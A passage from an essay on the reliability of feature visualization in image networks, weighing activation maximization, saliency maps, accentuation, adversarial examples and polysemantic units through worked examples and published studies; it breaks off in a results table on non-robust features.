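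Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue more broadly, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that the field relies too much on intuition, and that a vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. They compare looking through visualizations to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own preoccupations in inkblots. They advise that "one's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness".

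The main cautionary example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. When researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, many of these maps hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. The maps had seemed sensible because people find outlines meaningful, but they revealed little about the network.

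Optimized images are less exposed to this failure. A saliency map takes its shapes from a photograph, but an image that starts from noise has no photograph to copy. Olah and Jermyn trust a qualitative result when it contains structure that is too complex to be chance and has no other possible source, which they call the signal of structure. They think DeepDream's pictures pass this test and many saliency maps don't. Their view is most convincing for pictures made from noise, since DeepDream also worked on photographs. But passing establishes only that the network contains some structure, "even if we don't understand it", and not that the structure is a wing detector.

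Running the same analysis on networks with random weights and comparing the results could strengthen the finding. In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis detected activity related to emotion. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing against randomized networks because several methods, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, have produced plausible explanations of them. Twenty randomized networks can be enough, since if training made no difference, the trained network's picture would look more wing-like than all twenty others only one time in 21. The test would be worth running for the wing unit, although a unit for whole airplanes could also pass.

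Leavitt and Morcos also worry that a picture encourages people to assume that it is typical of what activates the neuron, that the neuron does a definite part of the network's work, and that the neuron is typical of the network. They challenge the first assumption with an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. If a neuron responds to random static, optimization might produce a plain gray square, because the static varies around gray. The square would look nothing like the static that activates the neuron in practice.

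They then show how to improve a hypothesis in stages, using neurons that respond selectively to some feature. Their examples translate easily to wings.

| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos on selective neurons | Equivalent for wings |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | They are the foundation of how networks function | The network understands wings |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, such neurons should exist | Some unit's optimized image should show wings |
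| Average | Silencing them should lower accuracy | Silencing the wing unit should lower accuracy |
| Strong | Silencing neurons for one feature should lower accuracy on images with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, silencing a combination should do more harm | Silencing the wing unit should lower accuracy on images with wings. If the network spreads wings over many units, silencing the matching direction should do more harm |

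An optimized image can support, at most, the hypothesis in the second row. That hypothesis could turn out false, but confirming it reveals little about how the network works.

Leavitt and Morcos list *Zoom In* among work that they say often relies solely on visualization or other qualitative evidence. That is unfair to the paper's account of curve detectors, which also uses artificial stimuli and handmade weights. Olah and colleagues also accept the demand for falsifiability. They say that anyone who understands a circuit, a group of connected units, should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The remaining disagreement is about how much to believe before anyone runs such tests.

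Earlier work by Leavitt and Morcos also gives evidence that networks can work without class-selective neurons, which respond to some classes more than others. They trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity. These networks mostly performed as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. This is weaker evidence about a wing unit in an ordinary network, which might respond to several classes of aircraft and still be used by the network.

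Interventions can also give unclear results. Lee and colleagues report that altering a supposed feature often changes several behaviors at once, or has an effect on some inputs but not on similar ones.

### Procedures tuned until the pictures look right

In its essay on these images, Explainable Intelligent Systems treats the process as two nested optimizations. The algorithm maximizes a unit's activation, and researchers repeatedly adjust the procedure to make the images as intelligible to people as possible.

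The essay compares this with a familiar abuse of statistics. A psychologist who keeps changing the rules for excluding participants will eventually get a result below the usual significance threshold, even if there is no effect. In the comparison, the network is the data, the visualization procedure is the statistical analysis, and the feeling that a picture makes sense is the threshold. Psychologists guard against the abuse by specifying the analysis in advance, but researchers working on optimized images had no such custom.

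So intelligible pictures can't confirm that a network's units are intelligible, because researchers would have kept adjusting the procedure until the pictures were intelligible. The essay's example is the fine-grained noise that regularizers are meant to remove. Removing it would be harmless if such patterns played no part in classifying photographs, but the essay argues that nobody has conclusively shown that they play none. It concludes that the images reveal the "most intelligible facet" of what a unit does.

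This objection is strong against the general claim that networks learn human concepts, but weaker against a claim about one unit. Suppose someone tunes a procedure until it produces readable pictures of dogs and bananas, then applies it unchanged to a new unit and gets wings. The tuning doesn't explain why the picture shows wings rather than teapots. The objection would be stronger if they had adjusted the settings for that unit until the wings looked good. Fixing the procedure on one set of units and reporting every result from another would remove most of this problem.

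### Images as a source of hypotheses

A middle position between trusting the images and dismissing them is to use them to find hypotheses, which other methods must then test. Several critics allow for this. Leavitt and Morcos say that a method need not test a hypothesis itself if it supplies an intuition that others can test. The essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems calls exploratory work a necessary first step, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its statistical requirements.

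A separate position judges the images by the hypotheses they suggest. A picture of wings is useful if "this unit detects wings" turns out to be worth testing, even if the test refutes it. The standard is how often such hypotheses survive testing, and whether they include ideas that nobody would otherwise have had. On this view, a large gallery of recognizable pictures suggests many experiments to run but adds little evidence that networks have concepts.

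Olah and Jermyn give visual inspection a larger role, pointing out that the discovery of cells was a rigorous result even though it consisted of looking through a microscope. In their own work, summary statistics made a new way of training sparse autoencoders look promising, until the researchers examined the resulting features and found that the statistics were misleading. So pictures can test a claim as well as suggest one, though in this case the claim was about a method's overall quality.

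Van Fraassen's philosophy of science, constructive empiricism, fits the middle view well. It holds that a good theory predicts what people can observe, and that they can use it without believing its claims about hidden mechanisms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this to sparse autoencoder features, which can be useful for prediction and control whether or not they are the network's real concepts. A researcher could likewise call a unit a wing unit because that name lets them predict its activation on new photographs. If "wing" and "tube with bars" gave the same predictions for every image, choosing between them would make no practical difference. But the researcher would have to justify the name by its predictions, and the optimized image alone doesn't provide those.

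The middle view has a weakness. If an optimized image were no evidence, there would be no reason to test for wings before teapots. Anyone who tests for wings first already thinks the image makes wings more likely, so they need some idea of how much more likely.

### How much one picture should count

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the unit detects either wings or whole airplane scenes, with sky and runway. Before making an image, a researcher gives wings a probability of 0.30 and scenes 0.70. A wing unit would produce a wing-like image with probability 0.9. A scene unit would do so with probability 0.6, because wings are a conspicuous part of such scenes. The image then shows wings, and Bayes' rule gives

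$$P(\text{wings} \mid \text{image}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.30}{0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39$$

A wing unit would be likely to produce this picture, but the researcher should still think that the unit probably detects scenes. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is $0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5$. If a scene unit produced wings with a probability of only 0.05, the ratio would be 18 and the probability that the unit detects wings would be about 0.89. Two people could therefore agree about what a picture shows and still draw different conclusions, because they disagree about how often such a picture would appear if the unit detected something else.

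Räz suggests building artificial datasets that could help measure this. The datasets would label intermediate concepts, such as body parts, as well as the final classes, and could be used to check methods like activation maximization. With rendered aircraft, researchers could vary wings, fuselages and sky separately, identify units that respond to whole scenes, and count how many of those units' optimized images show wings.

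The calculation also assumes that one of the two accounts is true, which raises the bad lot problem again. If the unit really detects thin bars, both accounts are wrong, and 0.39 is only the share of probability given to one of them.

Repeating the optimization from different noise gives weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests, because the runs share the same network and the same regularizer. If ten runs all showed wings and were independent, the likelihood ratio would be $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the probability of wings would rise to 0.96. But if the regularizer suppresses large smooth areas such as sky and favors compact shapes such as wings, it will do so in every run, and a scene unit will look like a wing unit in all ten.

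In the extreme case, the 0.6 means there is a 60% chance that this regularizer makes this scene unit show wings every time, and a 40% chance that it never does. Ten pictures of wings are then as probable as one. If the 0.9 works the same way, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the probability at 0.39. Real cases probably lie somewhere between these two calculations. The extra runs show how much the picture depends on the noise, but not whether they all share an error.

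A method with different weaknesses is more useful. Räz recommends robustness analysis, an idea from population biology with the slogan "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". He would combine optimized images with concept activation vectors, which compare a layer's activations on examples of a concept with those on other images, without optimizing any pixels. But the two methods aren't fully independent. Freiesleben notes that if basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, the vector for "basketball" may stand for "orange". Likewise, if all the example wings are attached to airplanes in the sky, the vector for "wing" could fail to separate wings from airplane scenes, just as the optimized image does.

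### Four disagreements about facts

We can't determine the actual values of these probabilities by arguing from principle, because they depend on what happens when people make and use the images. The two sides disagree about four aspects of what happens.

- **The source image.** Defenders expect wings to appear from many starting points, while critics suspect that a different start could lead to a different concept.
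- **The ignored shapes.** The stripes and smudges between the wings may be harmless leftovers, or they may contribute as much to the activation as the wings do.
- **What viewers learn.** People who have seen the picture may be able to predict which photographs will activate the unit, or they may only feel that they can.
- **Extreme and ordinary images.** An optimized image can push a unit's activation far above its usual range, and whatever achieves this may or may not explain how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

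## How the result depends on the source image

Every source image leads to the same change for some units, while for others a tiny difference between source images determines whether the final image shows a wing or something entirely different. Two units simple enough to work through by hand illustrate both cases.

### Two units worked by hand

A linear unit, $a(x) = w \cdot x$, has the gradient $w$ at every image. After $t$ steps of size $\varepsilon$, activation maximization has turned the source image $x_0$ into

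$$x_t = x_0 + t\varepsilon w$$

Activation maximization adds the same faint copy of $w$ to a photograph of a kitchen as it does to noise. If $w$ looks like a wing, subtracting the source image from the result will show the same wing, whichever source image was used.

The second unit outputs the larger of two numbers, $a(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Here $x_1$ is the amount of "wing" in an image and $x_2$ is the amount of "propeller", and for simplicity an image consists of nothing else. Raising the smaller number has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore $(1, 0)$ when the image has more wing and $(0, 1)$ when it has more propeller. With a step size of 0.5, two nearly identical source images move apart:

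| Step | Slightly more wing at the start | Slightly more propeller at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.7) |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.2) |
| 3 | (1.7, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.7) |
| 4 | (2.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 2.2) |

Both runs end with an activation of 2.2. A researcher who made only one of them would probably call this a wing unit after the first or a propeller unit after the second. Either name would be half right, and the single run would give no sign that the label was incomplete.

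With a penalty of $\lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, the objective has two peaks, at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each is a local maximum, so any small change lowers the objective, even if a better image exists elsewhere. A peak's basin of attraction is the set of source images that lead to it. Here, the line $x_1 = x_2$ separates the two basins.

The penalty also shrinks whatever the unit doesn't respond to. It removes a quarter of the smaller number at each step, so after four steps the leftover 0.1 has shrunk to about 0.03. Some of the source image is therefore still visible after a few steps, but almost none is after many. The source image still determined which peak the run climbed, so a picture of wings can depend completely on a source image that is no longer visible in it.

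The peaks can also differ in height. If the unit were $\max(x_1, 1.5x_2)$, the objective would reach 2.25 at the propeller peak but only 1 at the wing peak. A run from (0.2, 0.1) would still climb the wing peak, because 0.2 is more than $1.5 \times 0.1$, and the run would not show that a higher peak existed.

Real images have far more than two numbers, so nobody can draw the boundaries between their basins. *Feature Visualization* adds that the boundaries depend on how the researcher encodes the image. Adjusting spatial frequencies instead of pixels leaves the peaks where they are but can stretch some basins and shrink others. Two researchers who start from the same image but encode it differently can therefore end up at different peaks.

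### Noise starts usually agree

Different random starts often converge to similar results despite the many possible peaks, according to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues. Erhan and colleagues usually found the same in their small networks in 2009. *Feature Accentuation* describes this convergence as a limitation of the method in current classifiers, because a researcher who wants several explanations of a unit mostly gets one.

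This agreement favors the defenders, but there is another reason to discount it besides the shared regularizer. Two noise images differ in nearly every pixel, but they look alike to a person and contain no recognizable object. A hundred of them may sample only a small region of all possible images. If that region lies mostly inside one peak's basin of attraction, almost every run will reach that peak, even if many others exist.

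In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a model that takes activations from a network trained on video and predicts how strongly about 20,000 points on the human cortex would respond in a brain scanner. The unit was the average predicted response of one brain region. Bladon and Bent chose seven regions and ran five random starts for each, with 3,000 steps per run and the same settings throughout. They subtracted the average predicted response of the rest of the cortex because the images otherwise tended to excite many regions at once. They used no image model that could have supplied familiar objects.

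The images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, differed in layout but contained eye-like areas, nose ridges and outlines of mouths or jaws. For a region that responds to motion, all five runs produced streaks, even though the researchers were optimizing still images. In every region, the restarts changed the picture's geometry but not the kind of picture.

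Two details weaken the result for faces. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five published images with the clearest face their procedure had produced, so only the other four are ordinary restarts. They also knew which region each image came from when they described it.

The place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, gave the most consistent images of all seven regions. All five of its images showed parallel straight lines, which do not obviously depict a place, and Bladon and Bent decline to interpret them further. Agreement between images from different starting points makes it less likely that they are accidents of the noise, but it does not establish what they depict.

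The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like one either. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing a representative image by looking through the results of several restarts, not by taking the highest activation. That is sensible for choosing an illustration but would be a mistake when gathering evidence. If a researcher makes five images of a unit and publishes the one that looks most like a wing, the choice reflects the researcher's idea of a wing more than what the unit responds to. Erhan and colleagues kept the image with the highest activation out of nine, a rule that at least doesn't depend on what the image looks like. Publishing all the images would be better than either method.

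Even with a fixed source image, the result can vary. When Bladon and Bent repeated runs with the same random seed, small rounding differences on the graphics card led to different images, though these were still faces.

### Starting from a photograph

Photographs differ from one another far more than noise images do. When Mordvintsev and colleagues made the DeepDream pictures, they noticed that what appeared depended on what was in the photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

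The pagodas are evidence that some units in the layer respond a little to horizons. They don't show whether any single unit would give different pictures from different starting images, because DeepDream strengthens a whole layer. Suppose that a layer consists of a wing unit with activation $x_1$ and a propeller unit with activation $x_2$. DeepDream maximizes squared activations, so each step of 0.5 doubles both numbers. Four steps take (0.2, 0.1) to (3.2, 1.6), but if the photograph has no propeller and $x_2$ starts at 0, it stays at 0. The photograph therefore mostly determines which units the procedure strengthens.

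The school bus example involves a single unit. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced adversarial examples, made by searching for a very small change to a photograph that would cause a network to give it a chosen wrong label. In one well-known case, the altered photograph was labeled "ostrich", though a person would still see a school bus. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), people could not see the differences in such ImageNet pictures at all, and other networks often misclassified the same altered picture, including networks with different architectures.

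A linear unit shows how such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose an image consists of 120,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the unit's weights have an average size of 0.05. Changing every number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 256, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the activation by $120{,}000 \times 0.004 \times 0.05 = 24$, although no pixel looks different. The weakness is not limited to the networks of 2013, as the title of a theoretical paper indicates: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

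*Learned Features* points out that making an adversarial example and visualizing a feature are closely related, since both maximize a unit's activation. They differ in the source image, and an adversarial example also changes that image as little as possible. For the same "ostrich" output, feature visualization gives a picture with several ostrich heads, while the adversarial procedure gives a picture of a bus.

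Nobody concludes from the second picture that the output detects buses, because everyone knows the bus was already in the source image. Likewise, if a researcher starts from a photograph of an airliner and the result has wings, the wings are no evidence about the unit. The evidence lies in the difference between the source image and the result. For the bus, that difference is a faint pattern that people can't interpret, and whether such patterns matter is a separate question.

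### Keeping the photograph and still seeing a change

Researchers who started from photographs used to get one of two unhelpful results. If they let the image change freely, strange objects spread all over it, as in DeepDream. If they forced it to stay close to the photograph, they got an adversarial example with no visible change. Accentuation is an attempt to find something in between. The method in *Feature Accentuation* looks for

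$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda \lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \rVert \,\big]$$

where $f_\ell(x)$ stands for all the activations in layer $\ell$ of the same network. The penalty doesn't measure how much the pixels have changed. It measures how differently an early layer of the network responds to the new image and to the original. At each step, the method applies 16 random crops with added noise to both images and averages the results.

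The result depends a good deal on the layer where the distance is measured. When the researchers measured it in pixels, they got weak patterns spread across the picture. When they used early layers, the changes mostly strengthened details already in the photograph. When they used a late layer, objects appeared that had nothing to do with the photograph. The result also depends on $\lambda$, since a high value leaves the photograph almost unchanged and a value of zero lets it change greatly.

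Accentuating a photograph can show why a unit responded to it, which a picture made from noise can't do. A network had labeled a picture of a barber shop as a truck. Accentuating "truck" turned the folds of the shop's curtain into the side of a truck. The network had also labeled a picture of archery as a chainsaw, and accentuation turned the arrows' orange tips into the handle and their gray shafts into the blade.

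Accentuation will draw the target even where the network detected no trace of it. The researchers accentuated a photograph of an iguana towards the classes it had inhibited most. One of these was "school bus", and a school bus began to emerge from the iguana. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something bus-like about iguanas. The size of the change doesn't show whether the network detected the target, because a photograph that already shows the target perfectly may not change at all. The researchers therefore propose covering the parts of the picture that contributed little to the activation, as judged on a scale set by many photographs.

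Accentuating a photograph of a seagull could help show what the supposed wing unit responds to. Longer, stiffer wings on the bird would fit the idea that the unit responds to wings in general. A fuselage growing out of the bird would suggest that it responds to airplanes. Wings appearing on a teapot would also be evidence about the unit, but would not mean that it had responded to the teapot itself.

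### Ostrich necks in ten steps

The school bus example seems to show that starting from a photograph leads to invisible changes without strong regularizers. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, attribute this to the gradient itself. They kept the photographs, the target class and the number of steps the same, and changed only the direction of each step.

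Their idea starts from the linear unit, whose weights are a direct picture of what it responds to. A deep network isn't linear, but for any one image its calculation amounts to multiplying that image by a table of weights, $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, if one sets aside the constants that the network also adds. The table $W(x)$ is different for every image. To get a direction for the class "ostrich", Satkiewicz and colleagues use

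$$\nu(x) = W(x)^\top u$$

where $u$ picks out the ostrich score. They call this the pullback. The gradient also includes the way $W(x)$ itself changes as the image changes, and the pullback leaves that out.

In many convolutional networks, however, the two are identical. These networks contain switches that either pass a number on or block it, and others that pass on only the largest of several numbers. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore soften the switches when they work backwards through the network, so that a blocked number still partly influences the direction. This does not change the network's scores.

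In the published examples, ten steps along the softened pullback added recognizable ostrich necks, eyes and beaks to random ImageNet photographs without ostriches. Following the gradient instead, with the same number of steps and the same settings, produced mostly noise. These comparisons used class outputs from two convolutional networks and a transformer.

The team also changed 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this time using five steps, and evaluated the changes on five measures. One of these, infidelity, measures the error in using the direction to predict how the score changes when the picture is disturbed, so lower is better. On ResNet50, infidelity was 29.5 for gradient steps and 5.4 for pullback steps. Across the three networks and five measures, pullback steps did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, and the other was inconclusive.

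So starting from a photograph does not always lead to an invisible change. The same kind of starting image and target can produce either noise or a beak, depending on the rule for taking each step. The beak supports the defenders' view, since neither the photographs nor an image model supplied it. It also makes it harder to argue from the school bus example that networks have no usable information about how ostriches look.

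However, softening the gradient removes the guarantee that everything in an optimized image raised the activation. The two-feature unit $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows why. Its gradient goes entirely to the larger number. One way to soften it is to divide each step between the two numbers, with the larger share going to the larger number, for example in the ratio $e^{x_1/0.3}$ to $e^{x_2/0.3}$. Four steps of 0.5 then take (0.2, 0.1) to about (1.63, 0.67) instead of (2.2, 0.1). The image now includes a good deal of propeller, which a researcher might be glad to know about, but the activation of 1.63 comes from the wing alone.

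A sixth measure, which compares the change made for the target class with the change made for another class, points to a similar problem. Pullback steps often did worse on it than gradient steps. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that different classes may reuse the same structures in the photograph. That would be harmless for counterfactual pictures, but it would make it harder to attribute a neck to the ostrich class specifically. They judged the pictures without outside viewers and left hidden units to future work. Nobody has yet shown what pullbacks would produce for a unit like the supposed wing detector.

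### Choosing the start on purpose

If a unit has several peaks, a researcher can look for them deliberately. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used the network's own training photographs to choose where to start. For one class, such as "bell pepper", they

1. passed all of its roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and recorded the activations in a late layer;
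2. sorted the photographs into ten clusters with similar activations;
3. averaged the 15 photographs nearest the center of each cluster into one blurred image;
4. ran activation maximization from each of the ten blurred images.

The results differed in sensible ways depending on the starting image. One starting image produced a single red pepper on a white background, another yellow peppers, and another green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", the images included rows of produce, a cashier and the front of a shop seen from the parking lot. The network labeled some of the grocery store images "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than "grocery store", even though the researchers were maximizing the grocery store score.

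They also started from blends of two photographs, making eight mixtures of each pair. One pair was a close-up of ostrich heads against a blue sky and a group of ostriches far off on a plain. The results usually showed one type of scene or the other and almost never a mixture, which is how the max unit behaves on either side of its dividing line. The starting image determined the type of scene, but the details came from the network and the regularizers, since the optimization redrew the birds and changed how many there were.

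Some starting images had no such effect. The optimization produced whole peppers when it started from photographs of stuffed or cut ones. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training photographs that their basin is much larger. If the second explanation is right, the share of starting images that lead to wings reflects the size of the basin for wings, and may be a poor guide to how often wings activate the unit in ordinary photographs.

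If activation maximization starts from an average of pepper photographs and produces a pepper, it may simply have sharpened what was already there. Nguyen and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, since an average of 15 photographs contains a faint version of each. The objection is weaker because, for some hidden units, the result showed no trace of the source image. One unit produced a yellow dog from an image of a photocopier and also from one of a truck. Another produced something like a turtle wearing goggles, even from blurred images of human faces and of cars.

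The activation maximization images for the turtle unit were consistent with one another, but the photographs that activated it most varied. Those photographs included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which suggested the label "something underwater". However, a metal bell, human heads and car wheels also activated the unit, which counts against that label. Heat maps suggested that a circular shape like a pair of goggles mattered most. The researchers could not decide whether the unit responds to that shape or to a mixture of unrelated things.

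If different source images lead to different results, that is one sign that a unit responds to several things, but such a unit could easily produce the same picture from every source image. Suppose a unit computes $a(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts of wing and propeller in the image. The gradient is $(1, 1)$ everywhere, so optimization adds equal amounts of both to any source image, and all the resulting pictures would show the same combination of wing and propeller.

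A diversity term has a similar effect without requiring anyone to choose the starting images, because it can push two runs toward different peaks when both would otherwise have climbed the wing peak. Nguyen and colleagues list other methods in their survey, such as adding noise at every step or activating two units together. For instance, maximizing a bird unit with an "apron" unit produces a different bird from maximizing it with a "candles" unit. They also ask how different the images should be and how to measure the difference, but nobody has a principled answer.

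For a linear unit, a change perpendicular to $w$ doesn't affect the activation, so the optimization can add any such change that increases the diversity reward. Stray eyes could appear in an image this way. When a new shape appears only with a diversity term, a researcher should check whether the activation falls when the shape is removed.

### Cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies

Freiesleben doubts that one picture can represent a unit, and he supports this doubt with three images of a single unit. He sees cat heads in one, car fronts in another and bee bodies in the third.

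The doubt is reasonable, but his example can't show what the source image contributes because, as his caption notes, both the source images and the objectives differed between the three runs. *Feature Visualization* found varied pictures for this unit, number 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet, by adding a diversity term to the objective. Changing the objective alone can drastically change the result. For another unit in the same network, maximizing the activation gives wheels, while minimizing it gives something that seems to have eyes. Isolating the effect of the source image would require running unit 55 from many source images with the same objective.

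Freiesleben and the defenders also disagree about what the variation means. Olah and colleagues say that the unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and that these do not share some subtle feature. They call such units polysemantic and consider them a serious obstacle, because if one unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, a single weight has to represent 25 possible connections between meanings. Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure that the unit has any meaning.

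Photographs of both cats and cars activate the unit, so at least those two pictures probably reflect real responses. The bees are more doubtful because only Freiesleben mentions them. The 2017 article mentions car bodies and two types of animal face, and the 2020 essay replaces one of these with cat legs. Perhaps Freiesleben and Olah's group were looking at the same furry shapes, in which case some of the variation comes from the people doing the labeling. Photographs of bees would settle the question, since they should activate the unit strongly if his label is right.

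Later researchers have tried to separate the meanings before describing them. *PURE* (2024) splits a polysemantic unit into purer features according to the parts of the network that feed into it. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups the activations of a language model's neuron into clusters and refines an explanation for each. Its explanations matched the neurons' activations better than explanations from methods that describe everything in one pass.

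### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose that starting from ten different images for the supposed wing unit gives six pictures of airplane wings, three of bird wings and one of a ceiling fan. The unit might respond to wings in general, with the pictures showing different views of one concept, like the red and green peppers. It might instead be polysemantic. Or the fan might be an artifact, left over from the source image or produced by the regularizer.

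The researcher should first run the optimization from many starting images, not only from noise. A reasonable set would include noise images, blurred averages of photographs that activate the unit, and photographs of unrelated things such as photocopiers. The researcher should use the same objective, regularizers and number of steps for all of them, so that only the starting image varies. The researcher should also keep every resulting image that reaches an activation level chosen in advance, regardless of how it looks.

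The people who name the pictures should not know which unit or source image each one came from. They should describe each picture in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and the set should include pictures made in the same way for other units, as a baseline. If viewers write "wing" for half of the pictures from the supposed wing unit but also for a third of those from other units in the layer, the procedure probably tends to produce wing-like shapes whatever the unit. If the source image was a photograph, viewers also need a version that shows only what changed, or they will describe the photograph.

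Photographs of the things the viewers name can then help to separate the three explanations.

| Explanation | What viewers write | What activates the unit in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Several views of one concept | airplane wing, bird wing | both, and also wings that no picture showed, such as a bat's |
| Polysemantic unit | wing, ceiling fan | both, but little that resembles only one of them slightly |
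| Artifact | wing, ceiling fan | wings but not fans |

The line between the first two rows depends partly on wording. Someone determined to find a single concept could describe wings and ceiling fans as "blades that move air". Researchers can limit this by writing down the broader description first and then testing it on new cases. For example, ship propellers and hand-held fans should also activate a unit for blades that move air or water. "Something underwater" was a natural name for the turtle unit until the bell and the car wheels appeared.

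The rarer a result is, the more starting images a researcher needs to find it. If 5% of starts lead to ceiling fans, five starts will miss them about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). It takes 59 starts to bring that below 5%. The five restarts per region in the TRIBE v2 study were therefore enough to show that faces are common, but not to rule out other results. The calculation also applies only to the kind of starting image the researcher sampled. If ceiling fans never appear from noise, more noise images won't reveal them, but a photograph of a ceiling might.

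## Shapes that viewers ignore and shapes that regularizers add

Suppose that every source image leads to a picture with wings in it. Each picture still contains other things, such as stripes, smudges, a blue background and a fine speckle across the wings. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that wing-like elements in an image do not mean that it represents wings, partly because it probably also contains small shapes that people "blend out". (XAI is short for explainable AI.) How much this matters depends on what the shapes are and how much they add to the supposed wing unit's activation.

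### What the other shapes could be

A nameless shape beside the wings has at least four possible explanations.

- It may be part of what the unit detects. The stripes could be a crude version of the panel lines on a wing, and the unit might respond less to a wing without them.
- It may be context that the network learned along with wings, such as sky or a strip of runway.
- It may be a second feature. If the unit also responds to window blinds, the stripes could be blinds.
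- It may be an artifact of the optimization, with no bearing on how the unit responds to photographs.

Some artifacts arise because many convolutional networks shrink their grids by moving a filter two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. The gradient passed back through such a layer therefore tends to be larger at every other pixel, and many small optimization steps can turn this into a visible checkerboard. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes this as an important source of the fine patterns in unregularized images, but adds that nobody fully understands these patterns.

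The best-known example of learned context is a set of 2015 images of dumbbells with arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues hoped that a network would learn the essential features of each object through training. A fork, for instance, needs a handle and two to four tines, but can be any size or color. The arms showed that the network had not isolated the essential features of dumbbells, and the team suggested that visualization could help correct such errors.

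The arms were easy to notice because everyone knows that an arm isn't part of a dumbbell. If the training photographs had also shared a faint texture, perhaps from rubber gym floors, the network could have learned it just as well. The texture could then have appeared in the same images, but probably nobody would have remarked on it. The images also don't show how much the arm mattered to the dumbbell score. Without an arm, the score might have fallen sharply or hardly at all, and testing the network on photographs of dumbbells on a rack would have helped to find out.

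Even if a shape clearly raises the unit's activation, it may activate other units too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimized for the class "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The wings in the example might similarly activate half the units in the layer.

### Why viewers settle on the wings

People readily find familiar objects in ambiguous shapes. Mordvintsev and colleagues compared DeepDream to children watching clouds, and the comparison applies at least as well to people looking at its pictures. Once viewers have thought of wings, they interpret an unclear stripe as an engine or a flap and treat anything that doesn't fit as background. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and remember evidence for what one already believes, and a caption that reads "wings" strengthens it.

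Researchers who make the images share this concern. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that repeated patterns and unimportant elements can make an image hard to read or encourage confirmation bias. But neither they nor Freiesleben and König measured how many shapes viewers overlook. Researchers have measured how well people can use the images to predict a unit's response, which is a separate question.

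A network has no comparable reason to favor wings. A neuron adds up weighted inputs, and a stripe with no name enters the sum in the same way as a wing tip. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about whole classifiers. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over other patterns that predict equally well.

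### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after an opponent has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\,\big] > 0$$

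A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such features by building a training set that looks mislabeled to people.

1. They took a training photograph, say of a dog, and chose another class for it, say "cat".
2. They changed the photograph very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat. A person would still see a dog.
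3. They labeled the changed picture "cat".
4. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
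| Slightly changed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Slightly changed, same new class for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

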